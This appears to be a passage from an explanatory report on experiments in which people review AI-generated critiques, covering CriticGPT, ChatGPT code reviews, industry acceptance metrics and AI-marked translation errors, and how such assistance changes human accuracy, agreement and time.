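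Some of the false claims were hard to check. In one sample, CriticGPT criticized a short encryption program for importing a library under a name that could clash with an older, insecure library, and for discarding a tag used to verify the message. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of the comments is hallucinated, but don't say which. Pointing to a line makes a claim easy to find, but to check claims like these, a reviewer still has to know the library or look it up. Unfamiliar libraries were one of the reasons contractors missed bugs.

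*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) measured more directly how well programmers judge AI-written claims about code. In the experiment, 86 Python programmers assessed assertions, which are statements of what must be true when a program runs. They judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. If each judgment was a simple yes or no, their detection rate was 49% and their false-alarm rate was 26%, which gives a sensitivity of only about 0.6. An assertion describes what code does rather than alleging a flaw, so these figures may not apply to critiques. Still, they make it doubtful that contractors caught nearly all of CriticGPT's hallucinations.

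Raters agreed most on whether a critique named the known bug, which they had a description of. They agreed less on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks or hallucinated bugs, and the evidence that contractors improved on CriticGPT depends on those judgments. The raters also came from the same pool as the reviewers, so a false claim that convinced a reviewer could easily convince a rater too, and would then be missing from the hallucination rate. The true rate may therefore have been higher than the measured one, particularly for assisted contractors, who had already removed the claims that looked wrong to someone with their background.

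### A second look at "flawless" answers

The researchers also used CriticGPT to recheck old training data. They took many ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not about code, and used a version of CriticGPT without the search procedure to critique each one. Whenever a critique listed an alleged problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor found that the critique had identified a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate exercise without critiques, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

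The 6% and the 24% describe different sets of answers, so the gap between them doesn't mean that critiques made people four times as good at finding errors. The 6% comes from answers rated "flawless", while the 24% comes only from the ones CriticGPT had objected to. The paper doesn't report what share that was. If CriticGPT objected to a quarter of the answers, 24% of that quarter would be 6% of all the answers, no more than the second contractors found on their own. If it objected to nearly all of them, most of the fourfold difference would remain.

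The comparison is more useful for deciding which answers to recheck. A review of an answer that CriticGPT flagged was about four times as likely to end in a much lower rating as an unaided review of a "flawless" answer. Much lower ratings were even more common when the researchers started with the critiques that the reward model scored highest, which also contained fewer hallucinations.

In the other 76% of cases, the alleged problem didn't substantially lower the rating, because it was false, it was minor, or the contractor wasn't convinced. Contractors may also have been wrong in some of the 24%. The paper describes no independent check on whether the problems they accepted were real.

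### Better critiques without better verdicts

In the main test, contractors wrote critiques but didn't decide whether a program was good enough to use. McAleese and colleagues tested such decisions separately, in experiments described in the appendix. They used hard contest-style programming problems, where a suite of tests shows whether a solution is correct. They generated many solutions to each problem and formed pairs in which one solution passed and the other failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one and could not run the code. Seeing a critique of each solution made no statistically significant difference to their accuracy.

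This is the paper's only direct test of whether critiques lead people to the right verdict, but the critic was weak. It was an early version without the search procedure, and it had one attempt at each critique, whereas the researchers had needed many attempts to get a correct solution at all. It mostly failed to spot what was wrong with the failing programs, so contractors rarely saw a correct critique and the result is poor evidence about what they would do with one. In the earliest 2022 experiments, model-written critiques had also produced no clear gain in accuracy when labelers compared answers. In both projects, OpenAI showed that people write down more flaws with help, but did not show that they choose better between two answers.

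The researchers wanted the critiques to improve the data used to train models. They assumed, but didn't test, that catching more bugs would give better data and that better data would give better models. They note that this could fail because contractors' mistakes vary from person to person, while a critic that makes the same mistake every time can push all of them in the same direction, and the model in training may learn that bias.

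CriticGPT's developers also tried a holistic judgment, training models to estimate the probability that someone had tampered with a program. These estimates were a poor guide to whether a critic would find the bug. In the tenth of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still named the planted bug about 54% of the time, so a critique would often have pointed a reviewer to a bug that the estimate gave no warning of. With the 2022 summaries, by contrast, the overall estimate picked out bad work better than the critiques did. The CriticGPT paper reports no test in which contractors saw the overall estimate, so it can't show whether the estimate or the critique helps people more.

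### Sound programs, natural bugs and longer code

Every program in the main comparison had a known bug, so the experiment has no false-alarm rate for sound code and can't show how often a pre-filled critique would lead a contractor to reject a good program. This is a serious gap because the critic sometimes invents bugs, and any serious bug it reports in sound code must be invented.

Leike, who led the OpenAI group that built CriticGPT, had proposed a fuller design in an earlier talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. Evaluators would see either an original answer or a deliberately damaged version, chosen at random, and some would have AI help. They would have to say which version they had or, better, find the flaw. Including the originals lets such a test measure false alarms as well as detection. The main CriticGPT comparison, however, used only the damaged versions and the natural bugs.

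A member of Leike's audience objected that an evaluator might detect the tampering from some trace the edit leaves, without understanding the flaw. Leike agreed that removing such traces could be difficult. The CriticGPT results are a partial answer. Among the models that estimated the probability of tampering, small ones struggled to tell damaged programs from untouched ones, so the edits left no obvious trace, but larger ones did steadily better.

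The planted bugs weren't representative, even though they left no trace. They were more severe on average than natural bugs and harder for people to find. Because CriticGPT was trained on planted bugs, without the search procedure it tended to leave out kinds of error that contractors had rarely planted, and on natural bugs it could be less comprehensive than ordinary ChatGPT. The search made up for this by forcing it to comment on more passages.

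The programs were also short. In the training data, the damaged answers averaged about 400 tokens (words or pieces of words), and 95% had no more than about 660. Reviewers never had to move between files or work out how a change in one place affects code elsewhere. Each of CriticGPT's comments refers to a particular passage, and McAleese and colleagues did not investigate bugs spread over many lines. A reviewer who checks each comment against the lines it quotes may have little reason to look for such a bug.

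## Professional developers given an automated code review

Contractors reported more bugs with CriticGPT, but many developers get AI reviews from a general-purpose chatbot instead. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested how such a review affects professionals. They also gave some developers a review that named every planted flaw, which helps separate the quality of the AI's list from how people use it.

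### Twelve programs, three kinds of review

The 29 developers had 11 years of programming experience on average, and all but one were working as developers at the time. They reviewed small programs between 75 and 528 lines long, such as a stopwatch, a to-do list and a tic-tac-toe game. There were six programs, each in a Java and a Python version. The researchers planted 48 flaws across the twelve versions, with one to seven in each.

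The researchers based the flaws on a catalog of what code reviewers usually find. Most of the flaws made the code harder to maintain, for example by duplicating a block or leaving a comment that no longer matched the code. About three in ten made the program do something wrong. They avoided bugs that crash the program because those would have been too easy to spot.

In the first condition, developers reviewed code that had no comments yet. In the second, the code came with review comments that ChatGPT (then running GPT-4) had written in response to a one-line request. The developer could keep, reword or delete each comment and add more, so this was a pre-filled critique like CriticGPT's. In the third, the researchers wrote a complete review themselves, had ChatGPT reword it, and told the developers that it was generated automatically.

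Each developer was supposed to review three programs, one in each condition, but not everyone finished. The team therefore picked 72 reviews, 24 per condition, with the same mix of programs in each. An "issue" below is anything a review reports, whether or not it is a real flaw.

| | No AI review | ChatGPT review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the supplied review (mean) | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
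| Supplied issues kept (mean) | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Issues the developer added (calculated) | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Share of planted flaws found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Total minutes, mean (median) | 42 (37) | 56 (42) | 57 (50) |
| Confidence, 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

### Longer reviews, the same planted flaws

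Developers given a ChatGPT review reported about four more issues than developers without one, but found no more of the planted flaws. ChatGPT's reviews alone identified 42% of those flaws on average. A developer who submitted the review unchanged would have done nearly as well as one who spent most of an hour on it.

Developers given ChatGPT's review found 50% of the flaws. The review had already identified 42%, so they caught only about one in seven of the flaws it missed. Developers working alone found about half of all flaws, and at that rate they would have caught half of the remaining 58% and reached 71%. This comparison is rough, because it sets a mean against a median and assumes that nobody deleted a correct comment. The flaws ChatGPT missed may also have been harder for people to find, but at least one was serious and quite visible: a number converter used base 8 for hexadecimal,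 which is base 16.

Developers given the complete review kept almost all of its comments and usually reported every planted flaw. The ChatGPT group missed flaws mainly because its list left them out.

Two developers from outside the experiment rated the severity of the issues from 1, for an issue the author could leave alone, to 3, for one that should block approval. Planted flaws averaged 2.2, additional issues that people found on their own averaged 1.8, and additional issues from ChatGPT averaged 1.6. In one comment that both developers rated as minor, ChatGPT described a method's logic as sound and suggested adding explanatory comments. The two developers' ratings agreed only loosely, and the paper reports a significant difference only between the planted flaws and the rest, so the gap between 1.8 and 1.6 may not reflect a real difference in severity.

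### Did the list narrow the search?

Tufano and colleagues argue that an automated review draws people to the places it flags. Developers without AI commented on 484 different lines of code in total, compared with 371 for those with ChatGPT's review and 407 for those with the complete one. Individual developers given an automated review did not cover clearly fewer lines, but their comments overlapped more with each other's. In one program, three developers working without AI raised eight issues in places where neither of the other two had commented, while three developers with ChatGPT's review raised three such issues. A second reviewer assigned to catch what the first one missed would therefore add less if both had an automated review.

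Some of this overlap is automatic, because people who keep the same supplied comments will comment on the same lines, however carefully they read the rest. The experiment recorded comments and actions in the editor, but not where anyone looked.

The complete review is a cleaner test of whether AI feedback narrows developers' search. It named only planted flaws, so a drop in other issues would suggest that developers had searched less. Without AI, they reported 7.7 issues, of which roughly two were planted flaws, leaving about 5.7 others. With the complete review, they reported 5.6 others. By this estimate, a short and accurate list did not stop them from looking elsewhere. The better evidence for narrowing is that they found few of the flaws missing from ChatGPT's longer list, but that result also depends on how hard those flaws were to find.

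### No time saved, even with a complete list

Developers without AI spent an average of 12 minutes reading and writing comments, while those given the complete review spent 17. They had to understand each supplied comment and check it against the code, which took longer than writing their own. They also still had to search the program, because they couldn't know that the list was complete. Reviewers using a real tool would have to do the same, since no tool can guarantee a complete list.

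The experiment doesn't show that AI reviews slow people down either. None of the time differences was statistically significant, and the team discarded 13 of the 72 timings as measurement errors. The ChatGPT group and the group without AI differed by 14 minutes in mean total time but by only 5 minutes in median total time, so a few very long sessions account for much of the gap in means.

Larger workplace trials have found that AI assistance can lengthen or shorten reviews. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomized trial at Meta in which reviewers took 5.5% longer when they could see AI-written patches responding to their comments. They felt obliged to check the patches before approving a change, and the delay disappeared once Meta collapsed the patches in the reviewers' view. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) cites an experiment with over 200 engineers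 in which an AI review assistant cut the average duration of a review by 23%. A shorter review is an improvement only if reviewers still catch as many errors, which duration alone doesn't measure.

Developers with the complete review found about twice as many planted flaws as those without AI, but rated their confidence only 0.3 points higher on the five-point scale, which was not a significant difference. Tufano and colleagues suggest that confidence depends on understanding the program, and that a list of problems doesn't help much with that.

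### The 89% of issues that reviewers kept

The paper's first headline finding is that developers considered most of the issues ChatGPT raised valid, based on their keeping 89% of them on average. The means in the table give a lower figure of 81% (7.1 out of 8.8). Both can be right if 89% is the average of the percentages for each review and developers kept a larger share of the issues in reviews that listed fewer of them.

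Neither figure measures how many of the issues were real, because nobody counted the false issues in ChatGPT's reviews or those that developers kept. The severity ratings can't be used to identify false issues either, because the scale had no value for a nonexistent problem. Of the seven issues that a developer typically kept, fewer than two can have been planted flaws, and it is unknown whether the other five or so were real. The number of issues ChatGPT reported varied a lot. It reported 14 in a 164-line maze program with one planted flaw, and none in a stopwatch program with four.

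False comments are common enough for this to matter. For *HalluJudge* (Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues, 2026), researchers checked 143 review comments that three more recent models had written about code at the software company Atlassian. In 32 of them (22%), the researchers found a claim that the code change did not support. If ChatGPT's comments had the same error rate, each review would have contained about two false issues, roughly as many as developers deleted. It is not known whether the issues they deleted were the false ones.

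People also accept criticism they have only partly checked. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged AI critiques of research papers point by point. One wrote that the AI "seems to be correct here" but admitted they hadn't read all the code. Another checked several points by asking a second AI.

### What 24 reviews per condition can rule out

An experiment this small can easily miss a useful effect. Tufano and colleagues fitted a statistical model of whether a developer found each planted flaw, and the estimated effect of ChatGPT's review was almost exactly zero. The standard error was 0.351 on the log-odds scale, so the 95% interval runs from about half the odds of finding a flaw to about double. A developer who finds 50% of the flaws alone might therefore find anywhere from 33% to 66% with ChatGPT's help.

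The experiment can't rule out a gain or a loss of ten percentage points, and either would be large enough to matter. The results are just barely inconsistent with the 71% that developers would have reached by using the list and searching the rest as well as they did alone. Even that is uncertain, because the statistical model treats flaws found by the same person as separate pieces of evidence, which probably makes the interval too narrow. The paper acknowledges that it may have had too few participants. But the benefit of the complete review is far too large to be due to chance.

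GPT-4's reviews are also a poor guide to current tools. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected bugs that people had confirmed and fixed in real projects, then had AI reviewers examine the changes that introduced them. The best reviewer, running Claude Opus 5, named the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time, compared with 47.7% for a model from five months earlier. On bugs that the original reviewers had let through and that were discovered only later, the best reviewer scored 64.2%.

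These rates aren't comparable with the 42% in Tufano's experiment, where most of the flaws concerned maintainability. Still, if developers keep the correct comments they get and add few of their own, a better list should raise the number of flaws they report. The flaws they still miss would be harder to find. Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers did worse on large changes and on bugs that require an understanding of distant parts of the code, and that their performance dropped by up to 25.5% on a company's private projects. The benchmark counts only the bugs found, not the false comments that came with them.

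### The same verdict with and without comments

A newer experiment comes close to the missing comparison between itemized and holistic grades. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) showed nine pull requests (proposed changes that a project can accept or reject) to 34 people, about half of whom worked as software developers. Each person saw three pull requests with only the AI's verdict, "accept" or "reject", three with the verdict and a list of comments, and three with the verdict, comments and explanations attached to particular pieces of code.

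| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Seconds per pull request |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 67% | 164 |
| Verdict and comments | 89% | 148 |
| Verdict, comments and explanations in the code | 77% | 166 |

The difference between 67% and 89% was the only one that remained significant after the team corrected for multiple comparisons. The AI's verdict always matched the project's real decision, so someone who agreed without reading anything would have scored 100%. The experiment could therefore measure false alarms, where people rejected a correct verdict, and these fell from 33% to 11% with the list. It couldn't measure hits, where people reject a wrong verdict, because it included no wrong verdicts. The comments may have helped people see that the verdict was right, or they may simply have been persuasive, in which case they would also raise agreement with wrong verdicts.

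The comments averaged 320 words, yet participants took no longer with them than without, so they must have skimmed the comments or spent less time on the code. The explanations did give some participants grounds to object. One overruled the AI because its argument seemed to contradict its verdict, though the verdict was right. A fault in the random assignment also made some pull requests appear more often in one condition than another, so the pull requests themselves may explain part of the difference.

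Gao and colleagues propose the obvious next step, which is to repeat the experiment with some of the verdicts deliberately wrong.

### Why acting on a comment proves little

Companies that deploy AI code reviewers rarely know how many flaws a change contains, so they track how developers respond to the comments. At OpenAI, developers changed their code after 52.7% of the comments from the company's own reviewer, and over 80% of reactions to its comments were positive, Trębacz and colleagues reported in late 2025. Developers at the appliance maker Beko marked 73.8% of AI comments as resolved, according to *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), but the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. At Google, developers resolved about 40% of the comments from a tool that checks coding practices, according to *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices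 in Modern Code Review* (2024).

These figures leave out any flaw that the tool doesn't mention, so none of them is a detection rate. Suppose a change has ten flaws. One tool makes four comments and the developer acts on three (75%), while another makes sixteen and the developer acts on eight (50%). If each action fixes a different flaw, the second tool has found eight flaws and the first only three, despite its higher percentage.

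An AI reviewer can even praise a flaw. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) looked at reviews of instruction files for coding agents and found that AI reviewers raised only 3% to 4% of the concerns that human reviewers raised. One file referred to a folder that didn't exist. A human reviewer objected, but the AI listed the folder structure as a strength. Developers don't need to change anything in response to praise, so counting the comments they act on would not reveal this kind of mistake.

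The share doesn't measure false alarms either. A false comment counts as a success if the developer acts on it, and a true but trivial one counts as a failure if the developer ignores it. Over-reliance raises the share, which reaches 100% if developers accept every comment.

The measured acceptance rate can depend heavily on which comments are counted. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, collected 332,693 comments by CodeRabbit, a popular AI reviewer, and studied the 31,073 that developers had replied to. Developers accepted 36.4% of these and rejected 56.3%. They dismissed about 24% of the answered comments as false positives. The accepted comments make up only 3.4% of all comments, but the real acceptance rate could be much higher, because developers may fix a problem without replying, and nobody knows how often they do. The false-positive figure also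 relies on developers' judgments of their own code, which can be wrong.

Even a change in the right place may not fix the flaw. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the example of a function that should reject any quantity of zero or below but accepts −3. The developer adds a check that rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. Alenezi built artificial revision histories to test a simple rule that treats a comment as resolved once the lines it refers to have changed. When the flaw was still present, the rule marked the comment as resolved 72.9% of the time. The rate in real projects may be higher or lower.

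Surveys provide even weaker evidence. In *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson*, Ramesh, Bose and colleagues (2025) had nine experienced developers use an in-house tool for fifteen days. Four said it saved them time. When asked what was wrong with its unsatisfactory reviews, four said the reviews sometimes only explained the code, three said they focused on irrelevant areas, and two said they were factually incorrect. Only two of the nine used the tool regularly. Nobody timed the reviews or counted the flaws that developers found or missed.

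OpenAI's account is franker than most about what its figures leave open. Trębacz and colleagues describe the value of a comment roughly as

chance it is right × cost saved − cost of checking it − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes ten more. A comment with a 50% chance of being right then saves 20 minutes on average, while one with a 20% chance loses a minute. This is a sensible way to decide which comments to show, but it leaves out flaws that the tool never mentions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. They also say that fewer merged changes have needed bug fixes afterwards, though they give no figures. That is a more useful measure because it counts flaws that both the AI and the people checking it missed.

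## Translation evaluators given pre-marked errors

People who evaluate machine translation often give both an itemized and a holistic judgment of the same sentence. Under a protocol called Error Span Annotation, an evaluator highlights each error in a translation, labels it minor or major, and then scores the whole translation from 0 (no meaning preserved) to 100 (perfect meaning and grammar). *Error Span Annotation* (2024), which introduced the protocol, found that scores calculated from the marks alone were less useful than marks combined with an overall score.

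In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024), an AI system first marked errors in the translations. Evaluators could delete these marks, change their severity or add new ones, and then gave an overall score without any suggestion from the AI. Because the AI only marked individual errors, the experiment doesn't compare itemized and holistic AI grades. It shows how pre-marked errors affect evaluators' own marks and their overall scores, and the two effects went in different directions.

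### Thirteen translations of the same text

The material came from the 2023 round of WMT, an annual conference where research teams and companies compete to build the best translation system. It included 207 English segments from 74 documents. The segments averaged 18 words, and each had 13 German translations, one of them by a human. The AI system, GEMBA, prompts GPT-4 to list errors. The team wanted it to mark too much rather than too little, because deleting a false mark takes less effort than searching a sentence for a missed error.

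The team hired 21 professional translators, all native German speakers. Two sets of evaluators reviewed the translations with errors already marked by AI, so the team could measure how well the two sets agreed. A smaller comparison group marked errors in the same translations unaided.

| | Marks per segment | Share marked major | Mean overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided evaluators | 0.45 | 37% | 81.8 |
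| AI alone | 1.51 | 45% | none |
| Evaluators with AI marks | 1.63 | 46% | 76.7 |

Evaluators who were given AI marks ended up with marks close to the AI's. They removed about a fifth of the AI's marks and added about 0.4 of their own per segment (calculated from the paper's breakdown of edits). Some of those changes only moved a mark, which required deleting it and drawing a new one. Others changed only the severity. In one sample, the German translation had turned the brand name "Mr. Coffee" into "Mr. Kaffee", and the evaluator downgraded the AI's rating of the error from major to minor.

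*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) describes the rise from 0.5 to 1.6 marks as higher "recall", meaning that evaluators found a larger share of the errors present. The count alone can't show that, because nobody established how many of the 1.63 marks were real flaws.

The AI marked no errors in 24% of segments, and evaluators added none in 88% of those. This could mean that the AI missed little, as Zouhar and colleagues conclude, or that evaluators trusted the unmarked segments. Distinguishing between these explanations requires segments with errors that the AI is known to have missed.

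### Garbled phrases that the AI left unmarked

The experiment's attention checks supply such errors. For every 100 segments, the researchers included 12 in which they had replaced part of the translation with nonsense, making sure the AI's marks didn't cover it. In the paper's example, "He postponed the meeting again yesterday" became "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never". The AI had correctly marked "He", which should have been "They", but "squirrels are never" was unmarked. Each evaluator also saw the intact version of the same translation elsewhere in the shuffled order.

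A garbled phrase is a flaw in the translation, and for evaluators given AI marks it is also an error in the AI's grading, because the AI didn't mark it. The paper measures in three ways whether evaluators noticed the phrase.

| Measure | Unaided | With AI marks |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator marked the garbled phrase | 56% | 71% |
| Garbled version received more marks than the intact one | 54% | 61% |
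| Intact version received a higher overall score | 86% | 76% |
| Average of the three | 65% | 69% |

Evaluators with AI marks were 15 percentage points more likely to mark the garbled phrase, which was the itemized task, but 10 points less likely to score the intact version higher, which was the holistic one. The paper's text hides this difference by giving only the average rates at which evaluators passed the checks, 65% and 69%, which make the AI look slightly helpful or at least harmless.

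Both gaps look too large to be chance, although the paper gives no margins of error. One full pass through the translations would include roughly 320 checks, and with that many in each group, both gaps would exceed three standard errors. This estimate treats the checks as independent, which tends to understate the standard errors because each evaluator did many checks.

The 71% suggests that these evaluators read beyond the AI's marks, unlike the developers who found few of the flaws that ChatGPT's code reviews missed. But the sentences were short and the planted errors absurd. Someone can notice the squirrels without looking at the source text, but has to compare the translation with the source to catch a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning. Even so, the evaluators left more than a quarter of the garbled phrases unmarked.

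With AI marks, garbled versions received an average of 4.48 marks and intact ones 2.19, an oddly large difference of about 2.3 for a single garbled phrase. Without AI, the difference was 1.0. Evaluators may have split the phrase into several marks, or the AI may have marked other words in the garbled sentences. If some of the AI's marks were right beside the garbled phrase, they could have drawn attention to it and raised the 71%.

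### Why the scores got worse

Unaided evaluators evidently noticed more errors than they marked. They scored the intact version higher in 86% of cases but marked the garbled phrase in only 56%, so in at least 30% of cases they scored the intact version higher without marking the phrase. Some of this was luck, since random scoring would favor the intact version up to half the time. For evaluators given AI marks, that minimum was only 5%.

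Marks are therefore an imperfect measure of which errors people notice. An unaided evaluator who sees nonsense may just give a low score, while one already editing a list of errors may be more likely to add a missing one. Part of the rise from 56% to 71% could come from people recording more of the errors they saw, rather than seeing more.

That doesn't explain why the overall scores became less reliable. Garbled versions averaged 52.6 points in both groups, but intact versions averaged 79.5 without AI and 75.8 with it. The AI's marks may have lowered the scores of intact versions, bringing them closer to the garbled ones and making it easier for ordinary variation in scoring to reverse their order. Evaluators may also have based the score on the marks instead of judging the sentence afresh. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

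The pre-filled marks seem to have helped with this kind of error when the reviewer's job is to correct a list, but to have done harm when the reviewer's overall verdict decides the outcome. Studies that recorded only one of these two judgments would have reached opposite conclusions, depending on which one they recorded.

### Less trust after an omission

Evaluators kept 84% of the AI's marks in the document just before an attention check and 73% in the document just after. Zouhar and colleagues interpret this drop as a slight loss of trust and a sign that people respond to the AI's mistakes.

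It isn't clear that deleting more marks was useful. Because the AI had failed to mark an error, evaluators had reason to search harder for unmarked errors, but not much reason to delete the marks it did make. The paper doesn't report whether the additional deletions were correct, so evaluators may have become better at spotting false marks or just more willing to reject any mark.

The checks may also have kept evaluators unusually alert. About a dozen times per 100 segments, evaluators saw obvious nonsense that the AI had missed, which reminded them not to rely on it. The number of edits stayed steady throughout the task, which the researchers take as evidence that complacency did not grow with experience. It might still grow in ordinary use, where mistakes are rarer and less obvious.

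### False marks

The attention checks tested only errors that the AI had missed. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues at Google (2025) tested false error marks. They gave professional translators existing marks to edit, without saying who or what had made them. In one document per language pair, the researchers added false marks to random stretches of one or two tokens that none of three earlier evaluators had marked as an error. They labeled each false mark a major error and mixed these marks with a human evaluator's real ones.

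| Planted false marks | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 82.3% | 70.8% |
| Changed but not deleted | 4.9% | 4.4% |
| Kept unchanged | 12.8% | 24.8% |

If only deletion counts as a correction, evaluators caught 82% and 71% of the false marks. The researchers had expected them to keep almost none. A few evaluators accounted for much of the over-reliance. One English-German evaluator kept 78.8% of the false marks, while the median evaluator in that group kept 13.5%. If an organization assigns one reviewer to each piece of work, the share of errors caught could vary widely depending on the reviewer.

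A random word labeled as a serious error is also easier to dismiss than a hallucinated flaw that resembles a mistake a translator might make. Evaluators could well detect realistic false marks less often.

The same evaluators deleted 25% to 29% of the marks that came from an AI system, only slightly more than the 21% to 25% they deleted of a colleague's marks. They also deleted 10% to 11% of their own earlier marks, so a deletion is weak evidence that a mark was wrong.

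The two teams also got opposite results when they compared how many errors the AI and people marked. Both used GEMBA with GPT-4 on translations from the 2023 WMT round, though Google added a second AI system and used only news texts. In the first experiment, the AI marked more than three times as many errors as unaided evaluators did. At Google, where the evaluators regularly do detailed error marking, unaided evaluators marked 2.7 times as many errors as the AI systems did. How thorough the AI seems can therefore depend on the evaluators it is compared with. When given the AI's marks, Google's evaluators ended with about 2.5 to 2.8 times as many marks as the AI had supplied (calculated from the reported edits), close to what they found unaided.

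### The time spent on each error

Zouhar and colleagues report that AI marks reduced the time per segment from 58 to 52 seconds, about 10%. They give more prominence to the time per error mark, which fell from 71 to 31 seconds. At Google, AI marks reduced the time by 12% for Chinese to English and 2% for English to German.

Time per mark can make AI help look better than it is, because the AI supplied most of the marks. An evaluator who accepted them all after five seconds, without checking any, would average about three seconds per mark. Counting only the marks people added themselves, evaluators with AI help spent about 130 seconds per mark (52 seconds divided by 0.4), and unaided evaluators spent about the same (58 divided by 0.45). This shows how much the result depends on whether the AI's marks are counted, but it isn't a fair measure of efficiency either, since evaluators with AI help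 also spent time checking the AI's marks.

The published figure of 71 seconds per mark is hard to reconstruct. Dividing 58 seconds by 0.45 marks gives 129, while dividing 52 seconds by 1.63 marks gives about 32, close to the reported 31. The 71 must come from a different way of averaging, which the paper doesn't explain, so the time per segment is the safer figure.

Not showing people the segments in which the AI finds no errors would save more. Zouhar and colleagues calculate that this would cut the cost by almost 25% and change the order of only one pair of translation systems. That may be acceptable for ranking systems, but it would not be for approving individual translations, because evaluators added marks to about one in eight of the segments in which the AI had found no errors.

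### Better judgment or a shared starting point

Evaluators given AI error marks agreed with each other far more than unaided evaluators did. The figures below are rank correlations, where 1 means two sets of scores put the segments in the same order. Scores calculated from error marks deduct one point for a minor error and five for a major one.

| Agreement | Unaided | With AI marks |
|---|---|---|
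| Two evaluators, overall scores | 0.376 | 0.533 |
| Two evaluators, scores from marks | 0.327 | 0.671 |
| Same evaluator two months later, overall scores | 0.222 | 0.486 |
| Same evaluator two months later, scores from marks | 0.282 | 0.689 |

Two people who accept every AI mark will agree perfectly on the marks, however many are false. The researchers acknowledge this for the scores calculated from marks, but they treat the overall scores as better evidence because people assigned those themselves. However, both people saw the same marks before assigning their overall scores, and the lower average score suggests that the marks influenced those scores.

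The researchers also measured how few segments each method needs to reproduce its own final ranking of the translation systems. Evaluators with AI marks did better than unaided ones, and about 2,000 annotations with AI marks did as well as 2,500 without them. GEMBA's unchecked marks did better still, but a method can score well on this measure by making the same mistakes every time.

There is evidence that one such mistake carried over. GEMBA, which runs on GPT-4, ranked GPT-4 first among the translation systems, and so did the evaluators who edited GEMBA's marks. Zouhar and colleagues see this as a sign of bias and suggest using different models to translate and to mark errors.

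A fairer test compares evaluators who had AI marks with people who never saw them. In the first experiment, overall scores given with AI marks correlated somewhat better with a separate set of expert annotations than unaided scores did. Riley and colleagues focused their study on this comparison, using as a reference a set of human marks that an evaluator had gone over a second time, with no AI involved. In both language pairs, evaluators with AI marks agreed more with the reference than unaided evaluators did about where the errors were and which translation was better, apart from one tie. Because the reference was made without AI, this agreement can't come from both sides starting with the AI's list, so at least some of the gain probably reflects better judgment.

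Part of that gain may come just from taking a second look. Google's evaluators added 30% to 41% more marks when they went back over their own earlier work. AI marks seem to provide some of the same benefit without a first human pass.

Delaying the AI's answer is another way to avoid a shared starting point. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a project in which annotators classified what short texts reveal about their speakers and saw a model's labels only after recording their own. The model's labels could still help them notice things they had overlooked, such as that the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" is relevant to the label "vegetarian". This order keeps an independent human judgment for comparison, but loses the time that pre-filled marks are meant to save.

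### The evaluation campaigns of 2025 and 2026

The method was designed for WMT's evaluation campaigns, but the campaigns' published descriptions for 2025 and 2026 don't mention AI marks. For most languages in 2025, evaluators marked errors themselves and then gave an overall score, according to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025). The organizers also dropped attention checks because of their cost and "low reliability". Instead, they gave every evaluator of a language the same control task to measure how strict and consistent each person was.

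The 2025 results suggest that unaided human marks should not be treated as the truth. When a researcher rechecked Serbian translations, she found that evaluators had missed obviously wrong words and marked correct passages as errors. Agreement on the control tasks ranged from 0.17 for Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, and neither the time spent nor the number of marks predicted it. For example, evaluators of Chinese translations spent more than twice as long per segment as evaluators of Egyptian Arabic translations, but their agreement was only 0.23.

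Almaghout and colleagues tested four newer models on the 2023 translations, though none was among the strongest available in late 2026. On minor errors, the models' overlap with human marks was at most 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.33 between two people. An evaluator given a list pre-filled by such a model would still have to search for many of the minor errors, and evaluators often disagree with each other about those too.

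For 2026, WMT (2026) planned to have evaluators compare several translations of the same text on one screen. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested this on English-to-Japanese translations without AI marks. Showing three translations together instead of one cut the average time per segment by 31%, from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and evaluators' scores differed less from each other. An error in one translation can alert evaluators to the same error in the next, and they don't have to reread the source text for each translation. The 31% isn't strictly comparable with the 10% from the AI experiment, because the people and languages were different.

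The software that WMT chose for its 2026 evaluation, presented in *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026), offers pre-filled AI marks as a standard option. Researchers also use WMT's human judgments to test automatic grading systems. Zouhar and colleagues advise against AI marks for that purpose, since a system would then look accurate partly because people had started from its own answers.

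## Teachers and hiring evaluators given a single suggested score

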